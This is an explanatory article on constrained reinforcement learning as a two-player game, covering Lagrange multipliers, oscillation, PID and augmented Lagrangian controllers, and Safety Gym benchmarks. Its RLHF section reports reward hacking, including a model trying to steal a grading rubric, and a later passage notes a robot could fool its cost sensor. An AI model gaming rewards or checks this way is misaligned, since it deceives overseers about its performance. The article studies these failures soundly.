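# Turning safety constraints into two-player games during AI training

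## How a safety requirement becomes a game

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which engineers train a system to do a task well while keeping some measure of harm below a stated limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. The constrained version adds a second number, called the cost, which measures how unsafe a behaviour is, and sets a limit on its average. A common way to train under such a limit is to set up a two-player game. One player trains the system, and the other, the opponent, looks for violations of the limit or increases the penalty for them. "Player" is a technical term here, since the opponent is often a single number that one line of code raises or lowers. Researchers have used this method for simulated robots, classifiers and, more recently,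 large language models.

Suppose a robot can carry parcels across a warehouse by two routes. The short route, through the storage aisles, gives 10 deliveries and 5 contacts with shelves an hour. The long route gives 6 deliveries and 1 contact an hour. The owner wants the robot to be fast but will accept an average of at most 2 contacts an hour.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Here it comes down to one number p, the share of trips on which the robot takes the short route; in most modern systems it is a neural network with a great many adjustable weights. Write R(π) for the expected reward, C(π) for the expected cost and d for the limit. The owner's wish is then:

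maximize R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

In the warehouse, R = 6 + 4p, C = 1 + 4p and d = 2. A policy is feasible if it meets the limit, which here means p ≤ 1/4. The best feasible policy takes the short route on a quarter of trips, which yields 7 deliveries an hour and reaches the contact limit.

The general model behind this is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained kind adds one or more costs with a limit on each. The classic textbook is by Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, who describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and minimizes one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Over a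 long run of steps, reward and cost become discounted sums:

R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] and C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, E stands for the average over chance, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. (The warehouse figures are plain hourly averages, which makes no difference to the argument.)

The constraint C(π) ≤ d limits an average, so a limit of 2 contacts an hour allows an hour with 20 as long as enough other hours are quiet. Without constraints, at least one best policy is deterministic. Szepesvári (2020) points out in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that when there are constraints, a policy that randomizes can beat every policy that does not. For the warehouse robot, always taking the long route earns only 6 and always taking the short one breaks the limit, but mixing the two earns 7 within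 the limit.

### An opponent that sets the price

Reinforcement learning algorithms push one number up, and a yes-or-no condition gives them nothing to push on. The Lagrangian folds the condition into the number:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

In the warehouse, the Lagrange multiplier λ is the number of deliveries the robot loses for each contact above the limit and gains for each contact below it. One player chooses the policy π to maximize L, and the opponent chooses λ to minimize it.

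Suppose the opponent chooses λ after seeing the policy. If the policy is feasible, C(π) − d is zero or negative, so a positive λ either changes nothing or raises the policy's score. The opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the policy its full reward R(π). If the policy violates the limit, C(π) − d is positive, and every increase in λ lowers the score. A robot that always uses the short route scores 10 − 3λ, which is 7 at λ = 1, −20 at λ = 10 and −2,990 at λ = 1,000. The score has no lower bound, even if the violation is only a thousandth of a contact, because the opponent can always choose a larger λ.

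So the worst the opponent can do equals R(π) for a feasible policy and minus infinity for any other. A player who expects that reply will choose the feasible policy with the highest reward, and this is the owner's original problem again:

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

The argument holds for any policy, whether it is a neural network or a lookup table. But it assumes that the opponent chooses λ after the policy is final and can make λ as large as necessary. In practice, training instead updates the policy and λ together in small steps, which leaves open where they will converge.

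### Saddle points and how training looks for them

The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses: both care about the same L and pull it in opposite directions. A saddle point is a pair (π\*, λ\*) from which neither player gains by moving alone:

L(π, λ\*) ≤ L(π\*, λ\*) ≤ L(π\*, λ) for every π and every λ ≥ 0

Game theorists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium. In the warehouse example, the equilibrium is p = 1/4 and λ = 1, which gives L = 7. When λ = 1, the short route scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the long route scores 6 + 1 = 7, so the robot gains nothing by changing routes. When p = 1/4, C(π) is exactly 2, so C(π) − d is zero and the opponent gains nothing by changing λ.

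At the equilibrium value λ = 1, every value of p scores 7, including those that break the limit, so the right λ does not by itself determine the right policy. This is one reason a fixed penalty falls short. Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors, where all strategies do equally well against someone who plays at random, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Likewise, p = 1/4 is the only policy that gives the opponent no reason to change λ.

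The standard method for finding a saddle point is gradient descent-ascent, in which each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that helps it. With step size η, the opponent's step is:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

One player raises the Lagrange multiplier while the cost is over the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is under the limit. The other player adjusts the policy to increase the Lagrangian L at the current multiplier. Training reaches a fixed point when neither update changes anything. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, define these fixed points for general games and relate them to first-order equilibria, where no small move gives either player a first-order gain. This condition is weaker than being a saddle point, because a large move might still benefit one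 of the players.

### When an equilibrium solves the original problem

A theorem of Lagrangian duality shows that, under three premises, the policy in any equilibrium of the game solves the constrained problem the owner wants solved.

The set of allowed policies must be convex, meaning that if two policies are allowed, so is the policy that chooses between them by a coin flip at the start and follows that choice throughout.

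The objective must be concave, which means that a policy that flips a coin to choose between two others scores at least the average of their scores. Expected reward meets this condition because the coin-flipping policy's expected reward is exactly the average of the other two, and the same is true of expected cost.

An equilibrium also has to exist. This is not guaranteed, because λ is unbounded and the opponent may have no best choice.

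Suppose (π\*, λ\*) is an equilibrium. If π\* broke the limit, the opponent would gain by raising λ above λ\*, whatever its value, so π\* must be feasible. If the cost of π\* were below the limit and λ\* were positive, the opponent would gain by lowering λ to zero. So either the cost equals the limit or λ\* is zero. In both cases the penalty term vanishes and L(π\*, λ\*) = R(π\*). For any other feasible policy π′, the penalty term cannot lower L below the reward, so R(π′) ≤ L(π′, λ\*). Since π\* is a best reply to λ\*, L(π′, λ\*) ≤ L(π\*, λ\*) = R(π\*), so no feasible policy earns more reward than π\*.

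Convexity and concavity are needed earlier, though those lines don't use them. These properties ensure that a player who wants to randomize over several policies can do as well with a single one, and they help guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

If no policy can meet the constraint, the game has no equilibrium. Suppose the warehouse owner lowers the limit to half a contact an hour. Even the long route averages one contact an hour, so every policy exceeds the limit by at least 0.5, and the opponent can always do more damage by raising λ. During training, λ grows without bound, the reward becomes negligible next to the penalty, and the robot learns only to avoid contacts. Engineers therefore often cap λ, but a cap that is too low can undermine guarantees about the constraint. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) proves a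 bound on the remaining violation that holds only if the multipliers stay below the cap on average. The paper's bound on those multipliers grows when the best achievable safety margin is thin, so the cap may have to be high.

The first two premises fail for neural networks. Averaging the weights of two networks generally doesn't produce a network that behaves like a random choice between them, and L is not concave in the weights. Cotter and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple two-dimensional example. The model is a point in a rectangle, and three linear constraints restrict it to a triangle inside. The objective is curved so that, whatever the Lagrange multipliers, the best point is a corner of the rectangle, and all four corners violate the constraints. The model player therefore always picks a corner, the opponent responds by changing the multipliers, and no single pair of choices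 is optimal for both players.

Randomization solves the problem in the example. Under general conditions, an equilibrium exists in which the model player chooses at random among several models, and Cotter and colleagues prove that m + 1 models are enough for m constraints. With one constraint, the player can choose between two models with fixed probabilities, as the warehouse robot does with its two routes.

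In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) describe a policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action. In these terms, reward and cost are linear and the set of possibilities is convex, even though the problem is not convex in the policy itself. They conclude that max-min equals min-max, so the order of moves does not matter, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy meets the constraints with room to spare. When the two values agree, a best policy and a best multiplier form a saddle point, as *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) also notes. For a network that can imitate any policy to within an error ε, Paternain and colleagues bound the error in visiting frequencies by ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ is 0.99. A flexible enough network therefore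 loses little, though this does not guarantee that small gradient steps on its weights will find the answer.

### Opponents that choose data and opponents that learn

An opponent can also leave the price alone and pick the data. Let U be a collection of data distributions (the ambiguity set) and R_Q(π) the expected reward when situations come from distribution Q. The game is:

max over π of min over Q in U of R_Q(π)

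For the robot, U might contain several warehouses, and the opponent always sends the robot to the one where it does worst. For a finite list of losses g₁, …, gₘ, Cotter and colleagues choose the model's weights θ to minimize the largest gᵢ(θ). They also show that this is equivalent to a constrained problem, minimizing a number ξ subject to gᵢ(θ) ≤ ξ for every i. The multipliers then weight the separate losses, with the largest multiplier on the worst loss.

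Or the opponent may itself be a trained model, such as a network that writes hostile prompts or hunts for answers that a scoring system overrates. If θ and φ are the weights of the two networks and V is the first one's score against the second, the game is:

max over θ of min over φ of V(θ, φ)

Here both sides are non-convex, so the guarantees are weaker. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) note in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* that equilibria may not exist, and that gradient methods may cycle or diverge even when they do. Their positive result covers two-layer networks that take turns updating, in games with a convex-concave core, and it requires layer width to grow roughly with the cube of the number of training examples. This explains why such training can work at all, but it falls far short of a guarantee for two language models.

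### Human feedback and reward hacking

In the warehouse, reward and cost can be counted, but helpfulness and harm in a chat model's answers can't, so developers learn a score from people's judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the three usual stages of this method, known as RLHF. Developers first fine-tune a language model on answers written by people. They then show annotators pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

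The reward model gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y), and the standard assumption is that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

A one-point lead means that the higher-scoring answer is chosen 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means 88%. Adding 100 to every score would not change these predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Comparisons alone therefore don't determine where the scale's zero is, so anyone who wants to impose a limit d on a learned cost has to set the zero some other way.

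The reward model is also an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy may drift away from its starting point and exploit the reward model's errors, which is why the usual objective subtracts a penalty for straying from the fine-tuned model. Reward hacking means earning high scores through behaviour that people would not rate highly. Rogero (2026) collects old and new cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. In an early case, a simulated boat circled to pick up power-ups and never finished its race. In a later case, OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. It scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning them. More capable models hack rewards in more elaborate ways. The evaluator METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in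 about 80% of attempts at an early set of its MirrorCode tasks, sometimes by trying to steal the grading rubric.

In theory, the game with a price needs little change to apply to language models. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, treat safety as a set that the model's distribution of answers must stay within, and interpret the multipliers as penalty weights that change during training. They prove that the equilibrium solves the original problem when the objective and the set of policies are convex. The proof relies on convexity in the probabilities of answers, though, while engineers adjust the model's weights. The paper's language-model experiments, on school mathematics and trivia, tested a method for making answers agree with one another, so they provide no evidence about safety limits.

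### Three ways for the game to fail

Training may not settle. The warehouse game is about as easy as such games get, yet plain gradient descent-ascent doesn't converge to its saddle point. If both players move at once, each step moves the pair (p, λ) at right angles to the line between it and the saddle point, which multiplies its distance from that point by √(1 + 16η²). With a step size of η = 0.01, the distance doubles in under 900 steps and keeps growing until p reaches 0 or 1. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, saw the same oscillation in a simulated walking robot, whose behaviour may be right on average over training but wrong at the end.

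Kalavasis and colleagues prove that in general smooth games, even with just one variable per player, finding an approximate resting point of gradient descent-ascent is as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. A Lagrangian is a milder case because it is linear in λ, but a game between two networks lacks that linearity. Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, found an obstacle that more computing power cannot remove. In their game, each player sets three numbers between 0 and 1, and the first-order equilibria form a closed loop plus one isolated point. No continuous, deterministic update rule that stays still at every equilibrium can bring all starting points stably to that set, because a solid box cannot be pulled onto a loop without tearing. The proof does not cover randomized methods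 or methods that aim for one chosen equilibrium.

The cost function may measure the wrong thing. If the warehouse robot has a contact sensor only on its front bumper, it can scrape along the shelves with its rear while C(π) stays below 2 and λ falls to zero, because the opponent adjusts λ using only the measured cost. A large λ can worsen this kind of reward hacking, since it increases what a policy gains from lowering the measured cost by any means, including fooling the sensor.

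A constraint may also hold in training but fail on new data. Cotter and colleagues call this problem vital but leave it outside the scope of their paper. Szepesvári's two-state example shows how a small change can cause it. A system starts in the left or the right state. Moving from left to right earns one point of reward but adds one unit of cost, while starting on the right lowers the cost by one, and the average cost must not exceed zero. If 60% of starts are on the left, the best policy stays there a third of the time, and its average cost is zero. If the share of left starts rises to 75% and the policy stays the same, the average cost becomes 0.25, which breaks the constraint. λ stopped changing when training ended, so it can't adjust to the new mix of starting states.

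## Adjusting the penalty in a one-variable problem and in Safety Gym

In the warehouse, a fixed penalty of 1 gives every mix of routes the same score, because deliveries and contacts trade off along a straight line. When the trade-off is curved, the best feasible choice can score worse than every alternative, even under the penalty that matches it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show this with a problem small enough to work by hand:

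minimize cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) ≤ d

In the notation used so far, the reward is R(x) = −cos(x) and the cost is C(x) = sin(x). Both increase along the interval, so the best x is the largest one the limit allows. For d = 0.5, that is x = arcsin(0.5) = 0.524. The matching multiplier makes the Lagrangian's slope zero at that x, so sin(x) − λcos(x) = 0, which gives λ = 0.5/0.866 = 0.577.

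Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty of weight w means minimizing cos(x) + w·sin(x). Both curves bend downward on this interval, so their sum does too, which puts its lowest point at one end. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and w at x = π/2. Any weight below 1 therefore leads to π/2, where the cost is 1, twice the limit. Any weight above 1 leads to 0, where the cost is zero but the objective is at its worst. At exactly 1 the two ends tie. Setting w to the correct multiplier, 0.577, doesn't help, because the sum at the constrained solution, x = 0.524, is then 1.155, its highest value on the interval.

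### Why the plain multiplier fails and a damped one works

Gradient descent-ascent has trouble here for the same reason. Even when λ is exactly right, x = 0.524 is the top of a hill for a player trying to go down, so any small error in x grows. The multiplier does react, but only by adding up violations, and by the time it pushes back x has moved further away. For small steps near the solution, the two updates combine into one equation for the error u = x − 0.524:

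u″ − 1.155u′ + 0.75αu = 0

Here α is the multiplier's step size divided by that of x, and the dashes mark rates of change over training. This is the equation of a weight on a spring, except that the friction term has the wrong sign, so it adds energy to the swing instead of removing it. In runs with the plain multiplier, Ramirez and colleagues saw x either oscillate around the solution or get stuck at an end of the interval, depending on d. At π/2 the sine curve is flat, so the penalty has zero slope there, whatever its size. At 0 the cosine curve is flat, so nothing moves x away once λ has dropped to zero.

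The remedy is to let λ respond to changes in the cost as well as to its level:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d) + κ(C − C_previous))

If the cost has just risen, λ jumps immediately rather than rising only as violations add up. In the spring equation, the friction coefficient changes from −1.155 to −1.155 + 0.75κ, which is positive once κ exceeds 1.54. Ramirez and colleagues used κ = 12, and after 1,000 steps both x and λ had reached the correct values at every limit they tested.

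### Fixed penalties against constraints

For many other trade-offs, some fixed penalty does work, but the engineer has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 points, half of them in class 0, and required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for that class. Meeting the requirement lowers accuracy, since only half the points belong there. They tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, first as fixed penalties and then as step sizes for the multiplier.

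No fixed penalty brought the average within a percentage point of the 70% target. The 14 smallest penalties left it between 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. With an adjustable multiplier, the average reached 70% for 15 of the 20 step sizes. For the five smallest, including zero, λ changed too slowly to reach the value it needed within 10,000 steps. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target.

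The successful runs ended with λ between 1.83 and 1.86. A fixed penalty of about that size might well have worked too, and the paper acknowledges that a finer sweep between 1 and 2.15 could find one. But the multiplier reaches a suitable value in a single run, without anyone having to know the range in advance. In a second experiment, on a network that could keep at most half its connections, a search over fixed penalties took seven complete training runs to get within one percentage point of the target. The wrong penalties wasted computing time without sacrificing training accuracy, which was at least 99.96% in all seven runs.

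Ramirez and colleagues argue from such cases that fixed penalties are a poor default whenever a requirement is not negotiable. On a curved trade-off, there may be no penalty that gives the right answer. Where one exists, engineers can't tell from a penalty's size what cost it will produce, so they have to retrain until they find the right one. The paper also argues that fixed penalties weaken accountability, because an engineer who lowers a penalty relaxes the requirement, yet colleagues may take the change for routine tuning. If the engineer instead raises the warehouse limit from 2 contacts to 3, anyone can see and dispute the decision.

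The paper accepts that penalties suit soft preferences, where a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable would be arbitrary. It gives two replies to the objection that penalties are simpler and usually good enough. A Lagrangian run can keep the same training code, with 2% to 5% more running time in two tests, and a compromise that seems acceptable can still break the limit. The paper also acknowledges that a limit met in training may be broken on new data, but says a fixed penalty offers no better protection.

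The strongest objection is that constrained training is itself hard. Engineers must estimate costs from small batches of data, the multiplier may oscillate, and the fixes for oscillation add more settings. Ramirez and colleagues reply that this calls for better methods, since a penalized problem is just as noisy and only moves the difficulty to choosing the weight. This is partly fair, but a classifier with 400 points can't show that multipliers are easy to tune in general. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, warns that they can be hard to tune. If the multiplier's starting value or learning rate is too large, the reward may be low, and if it is too small, the policy may break the limit.

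### Safety Gym and constrained policy optimization

Much of the evidence on that question comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released at OpenAI in 2019. The robots range from a moving point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. In a typical task, the robot must reach a goal in an open arena. A new goal appears each time it succeeds, until 1,000 steps have passed. The robot earns a small reward for getting closer to the goal and a large one for reaching it. Hazards are scattered at random, often directly in the way, and touching them adds to the cost. The robot senses its surroundings only coarsely. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) used limits on the cost per episode that ranged from 25 for the point robot to 200 for one Doggo task.

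Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimization (CPO), the main alternative to the Lagrangian method, in 2017. CPO keeps each new policy close to the last one, uses a bound on how much reward and cost can differ between two nearby policies, and projects the update back toward the region where the predicted cost is within the limit, rather than slowly adjusting a penalty. In theory, this nearly guarantees that the policy stays within the limit throughout training, not just at the end. But each update requires a slow search for an acceptable step length, and the predictions come from noisy samples.

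Simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better in the 2019 comparison, according to Stooke and colleagues, even though CPO has a stronger guarantee. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark with more kinds of robot, found the same order. Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, while methods based on CPO kept reward close to that of unconstrained training but were less safe, especially on robots with many joints. On robot arms, however, the Lagrangian methods struggled to earn any reward.

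### The multiplier as a controller

The Lagrangian methods still often broke the limit while learning a good policy. Stooke and colleagues saw costs overshoot or oscillate in most Safety Gym tasks, and they traced the problem to how λ accumulates. A plain multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which control engineers call integral control. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to d. The policy is then penalized most heavily when it needs no further correction, and the cost drops well below the limit. λ then falls, and it is at its lowest when the cost rises back through d.

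The spring equation above is a one-variable case of the general result. With g = C − d and a vector x of network weights, training follows

x″ + Ax′ + αg(x)∇g(x) = 0

where ∇g is the direction in which the violation grows fastest. The matrix A, which plays the part of friction, depends on the curvature of the objective and the cost. If A is strong and positive in every direction, the swings die out. Nothing in an ordinary neural network ensures that.

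Stooke and colleagues replaced the running sum with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, C − C_previous))

I is the running sum of C − d, kept at or above zero. The integral term, with gain K_I, is the old multiplier. It is still needed because without it a small violation could persist forever.

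The proportional term reacts to the current violation. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost over four updates is 45, 35, 25 and 15. With K_I = 0.01 alone, λ is 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. Adding K_P = 0.01 makes it 0.40, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, so the penalty rises and falls sooner. In the equation above, the proportional term adds a term to A that can't reduce friction in any direction.

The derivative term responds to a rising cost, even one still below the limit, so it can prevent a violation. It does not respond to a falling cost, so it never slows an improvement.

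Stooke and colleagues measured the effect by summing the cost above the limit over all of training, on four tasks with four runs per setting. In all four tasks, proportional control reduced this total over a wide range of K_I, up to about 0.1. On a hard Doggo task, it also reached combinations of high reward and low violation that no setting of the plain multiplier achieved. A large K_I on its own also removes the oscillations, but λ then swings between extremes and the robot learns less about its task. Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot in another Doggo task.

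This method adds up to two more gains to choose and some smoothing of the noisy cost estimates. Stooke and colleagues tuned the gains by hand. They also addressed a problem that affects every multiplier. If all rewards are multiplied by 10, the correct λ grows tenfold and the gains no longer fit. They rescaled the cost's influence on the policy to match the reward's, and training then ran almost identically across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

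Later groups did not always see the benefit. *Saute RL* (2022), whose method gives the policy its remaining cost budget as an extra input, reports no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers, even after much tuning. On a task with a simulated car, PID had a lower average cost than plain multipliers (13.7 against 16.7), but its highest-cost 1% of episodes reached at least 83, against 64 for plain multipliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, write that PID control frequently fails to beat the plain update, citing Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

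### An older method behind PI control

For several years PID multipliers had experiments behind them but little theory. That changed with Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference. It connects PI control, the version without the derivative term, to a technique from 1969. The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty to the usual one. While the limit binds, it is:

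L_c(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) − (c/2)(C(π) − d)²

The quadratic part vanishes when the cost equals d, so it changes the shape of the objective around the solution without moving the solution itself. In the cosine problem, the solution changes from the worst nearby choice of x to the best once c exceeds 1.54, the same threshold as for the damping coefficient κ.

A proof by Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien explains the match. When a constraint requires the cost to equal d exactly, the two methods produce the same sequence of models if κ = c and their starting points correspond. For limits of the form C ≤ d, the sequences differ, but both methods settle at the same solutions. With enough damping and small enough steps, PI control therefore converges to any well-behaved local solution if it starts nearby, including solutions that the plain multiplier can't reach.

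More damping suppresses oscillation and makes more solutions reachable, but too much slows training. The right amount depends on the solution, which nobody knows in advance. Engineers can still use schedules for c developed for the augmented Lagrangian, such as raising c whenever violations stop shrinking.

The proof assumes one gradient step on the policy for each update of λ. With several steps, only the first matches a step on the augmented Lagrangian. The rest keep λ fixed and follow the original Lagrangian, with its badly shaped landscape. In Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues took eight gradient steps per update of λ, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. The theorem makes their results less surprising but doesn't cover them. For such cases, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian itself.

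### Multiplier controllers in 2026

Three papers from 2026 go beyond PID in different ways. Each compares its method with older ones, but none with the other two.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to adjust λ. The controller treats everything that changes the cost, from sampling noise to the policy's own learning, as a single disturbance, estimates it from recent costs, and adjusts λ to cancel it. It steers the cost toward a target that starts at the current cost and gradually falls to the limit d. PID control is a special case of this method. The table gives the percentage of training during which the cost exceeded the limit, for four reinforcement learning algorithms on two robot tasks.

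| Algorithm and task | Plain multiplier | PID | Disturbance rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| DDPG, CarPush | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| TD3, CarPush | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75 | 73 | 71 |

PID beats the plain multiplier in seven of the eight rows, usually by a modest margin. The new controller has the lowest rate in all eight, but its lead nearly disappears in the last two, and results with PPO on RacecarGoal varied by around 20 percentage points between runs. Even the best entry is above the limit for 29% of training.

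The controller sets one of its gains automatically but leaves three other numbers to the engineer. The paper calls it robust to these choices, and every value tested in the main sensitivity experiments beat PID. But the choices still affect performance considerably. Changing one gain from 1 to 0.01 cut the violation rate on RacecarGoal from 70% to 20%. The paper's headline claim of up to 74% fewer violations matches a comparison of the 20% rate at this best setting with PID's 79%.

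*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that the opponent's best λ against a fixed policy jumps from zero to the largest allowed value as the cost crosses the limit. Adding a term λ²/(2β) to what the opponent minimizes turns this jump into a smooth rise, and a smaller β makes the rise more gradual. The method, SDLA, also gives extra weight to the costs of high-scoring episodes, so the penalty can begin before the average cost reaches the limit. A short numerical search then finds λ, with no multiplier step size to choose.

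In simulated running tasks with a cost limit of 25, SDLA exceeded the limit in 7% of training updates on a four-legged robot, compared with 39% for a plain multiplier. On a two-legged robot, the share fell from 42% to 13%. These results do not include a comparison with PID. Reward on the four-legged robot was practically the same, and runtime rose by about 1.5%. SDLA's multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as the plain one, so SDLA does not keep costs steady by keeping the multiplier steady. Starting the penalty early explains part of the gain, since a simpler variant that starts it at half the limit exceeded the full limit in 25% of updates on the four-legged robot.

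On HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see only first-person images, SDLA met the average cost limit in all 18 settings. PID met it in nine and never exceeded it by more than 5%, while the plain multiplier met it in three. SDLA also earned the most reward among the methods that met the limit. A limit can't raise the best reward available, yet in one task SDLA scored 19.5 and unconstrained PPO only 9.7. That difference must come from how well the runs learned the task, and the rival scores came from archived runs.

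SDLA needs values for β and the episode weighting, and a cap on λ. Yu and colleagues used the same values on both benchmarks, and the final cost stayed below 25 for every β they tried. However, the smoothing can shift the equilibrium away from the best feasible policy. Their proof of exact optimality requires a β that depends on the optimal multiplier, which is unknown before training.

In the remaining paper, Zhang, Yang and colleagues want the limit to hold in every state, not just on average. This takes a separate multiplier for each state, so they train a second network to output λ from the robot's current state. Earlier networks of this kind oscillated badly, partly because raising the penalty at a hazard also raised it in safe places nearby. The new version, SAC-ALaM, adds the quadratic term of the augmented Lagrangian. It also computes a target value for λ in each sampled state and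 trains the network to match it, instead of updating the network's weights directly from the violation.

Across eight tasks with five runs each, SAC-ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost, while PID damped some of the oscillation but often lost reward. The learned multipliers grow around an obstacle as the robot speeds up, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake. The convergence proof assumes that reward is concave and cost convex in the policy, which neural networks don't satisfy. SAC-ALaM also has the most settings of the three. Besides the second network's own learning rate, the engineer chooses how often to update it (every 200 policy steps in the experiments), how many matching steps to take each time, how fast the quadratic penalty grows and where it stops growing. The method also needs a tolerance, because requiring zero expected cost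 in every state made the policies too timid.

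## A walking robot that alternates between obeying and performing

Most of the comparisons so far count violations over a whole training run. But engineers usually deploy only the final policy, which can be bad even if the run was fine on average. Moskovitz and colleagues at DeepMind found a clear case of this in a simulated two-legged walker. The walker earns reward for walking and has to keep its height below a limit, so it should learn to walk in a crouch. With a plain multiplier, it instead alternated between walking upright, which violated the limit, and lying on the ground, which met the limit but earned little reward. Its final behaviour therefore depended on when training stopped.

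Researchers usually repeat a run with several random seeds and plot the average, which hides these swings. The runs swing at different times, so at any moment some curves are high while others are low, and the average looks steady.

### Two players circling a solution

The smallest game with this behaviour has one number per player:

min over x, max over y of xy

One player picks x to make the product small, and the other picks y to make it large. The only saddle point is (0, 0). With step size η, gradient descent-ascent moves both players at once:

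x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx

The players start at (1, 0) with η = 0.5. Since y is zero, x stays at 1 in the first step, while y rises to 0.5. In the second step y is positive, so x falls to 0.75, and y rises to 1. In the third, x falls to 0.25 and y rises to 1.375. In the fourth, x becomes negative, at −0.44, and y rises only slightly, to 1.5. Each player always moves in the direction that helps it at that moment, and together they circle the solution.

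They also drift outward. After one step the squared distance from (0, 0) is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

because the two cross terms cancel. With η = 0.5 the squared distance grows by a quarter each time, from 1 to 1.25, 1.56, 1.95 and 2.44. A smaller step slows the spiral but can't reverse it, since 1 + η² exceeds 1 for every η above zero.

The warehouse game spirals outward for the same reason. Its Lagrangian, 7 − 4(p − 1/4)(λ − 1), contains the product of the distances of p and λ from their values at the saddle point.

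### Right on average, wrong at the end

Average-iterate convergence means that the average of all the positions visited in training approaches a saddle point, while last-iterate convergence means that the final position does. In the xy game, the average can be close to the saddle point even when the last iterate is far from it. Each change in x equals −ηy, so the y values over K steps add up to (x₀ − x_K)/η, where x₀ and x_K are the first and last values of x. The sum depends only on these two values because the y values from opposite sides of the circle cancel.

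Over 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the players circle the solution about 16 times and finish 1.65 times as far from it as they started. However, the average of all their positions is at most 3% of the starting distance from the solution. A long run needs a small step size for this to work. With steps of 0.5 and no limits on the players' positions, the spiral grows so fast that even the average moves farther and farther from the solution.

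Constrained reinforcement learning has a similar guarantee, since reward and cost are linear in how often a policy visits each state and action. To use it directly, an engineer would store every policy from training and pick one at random for each use. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the constraint holds only on average over the random pick. Any single policy may break the limit badly. A walker that lies down half the time and walks upright the other half might meet a limit on average height without ever walking in a crouch. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, make the same complaint about published guarantees, because a good average can hide policies that oscillate and overshoot.

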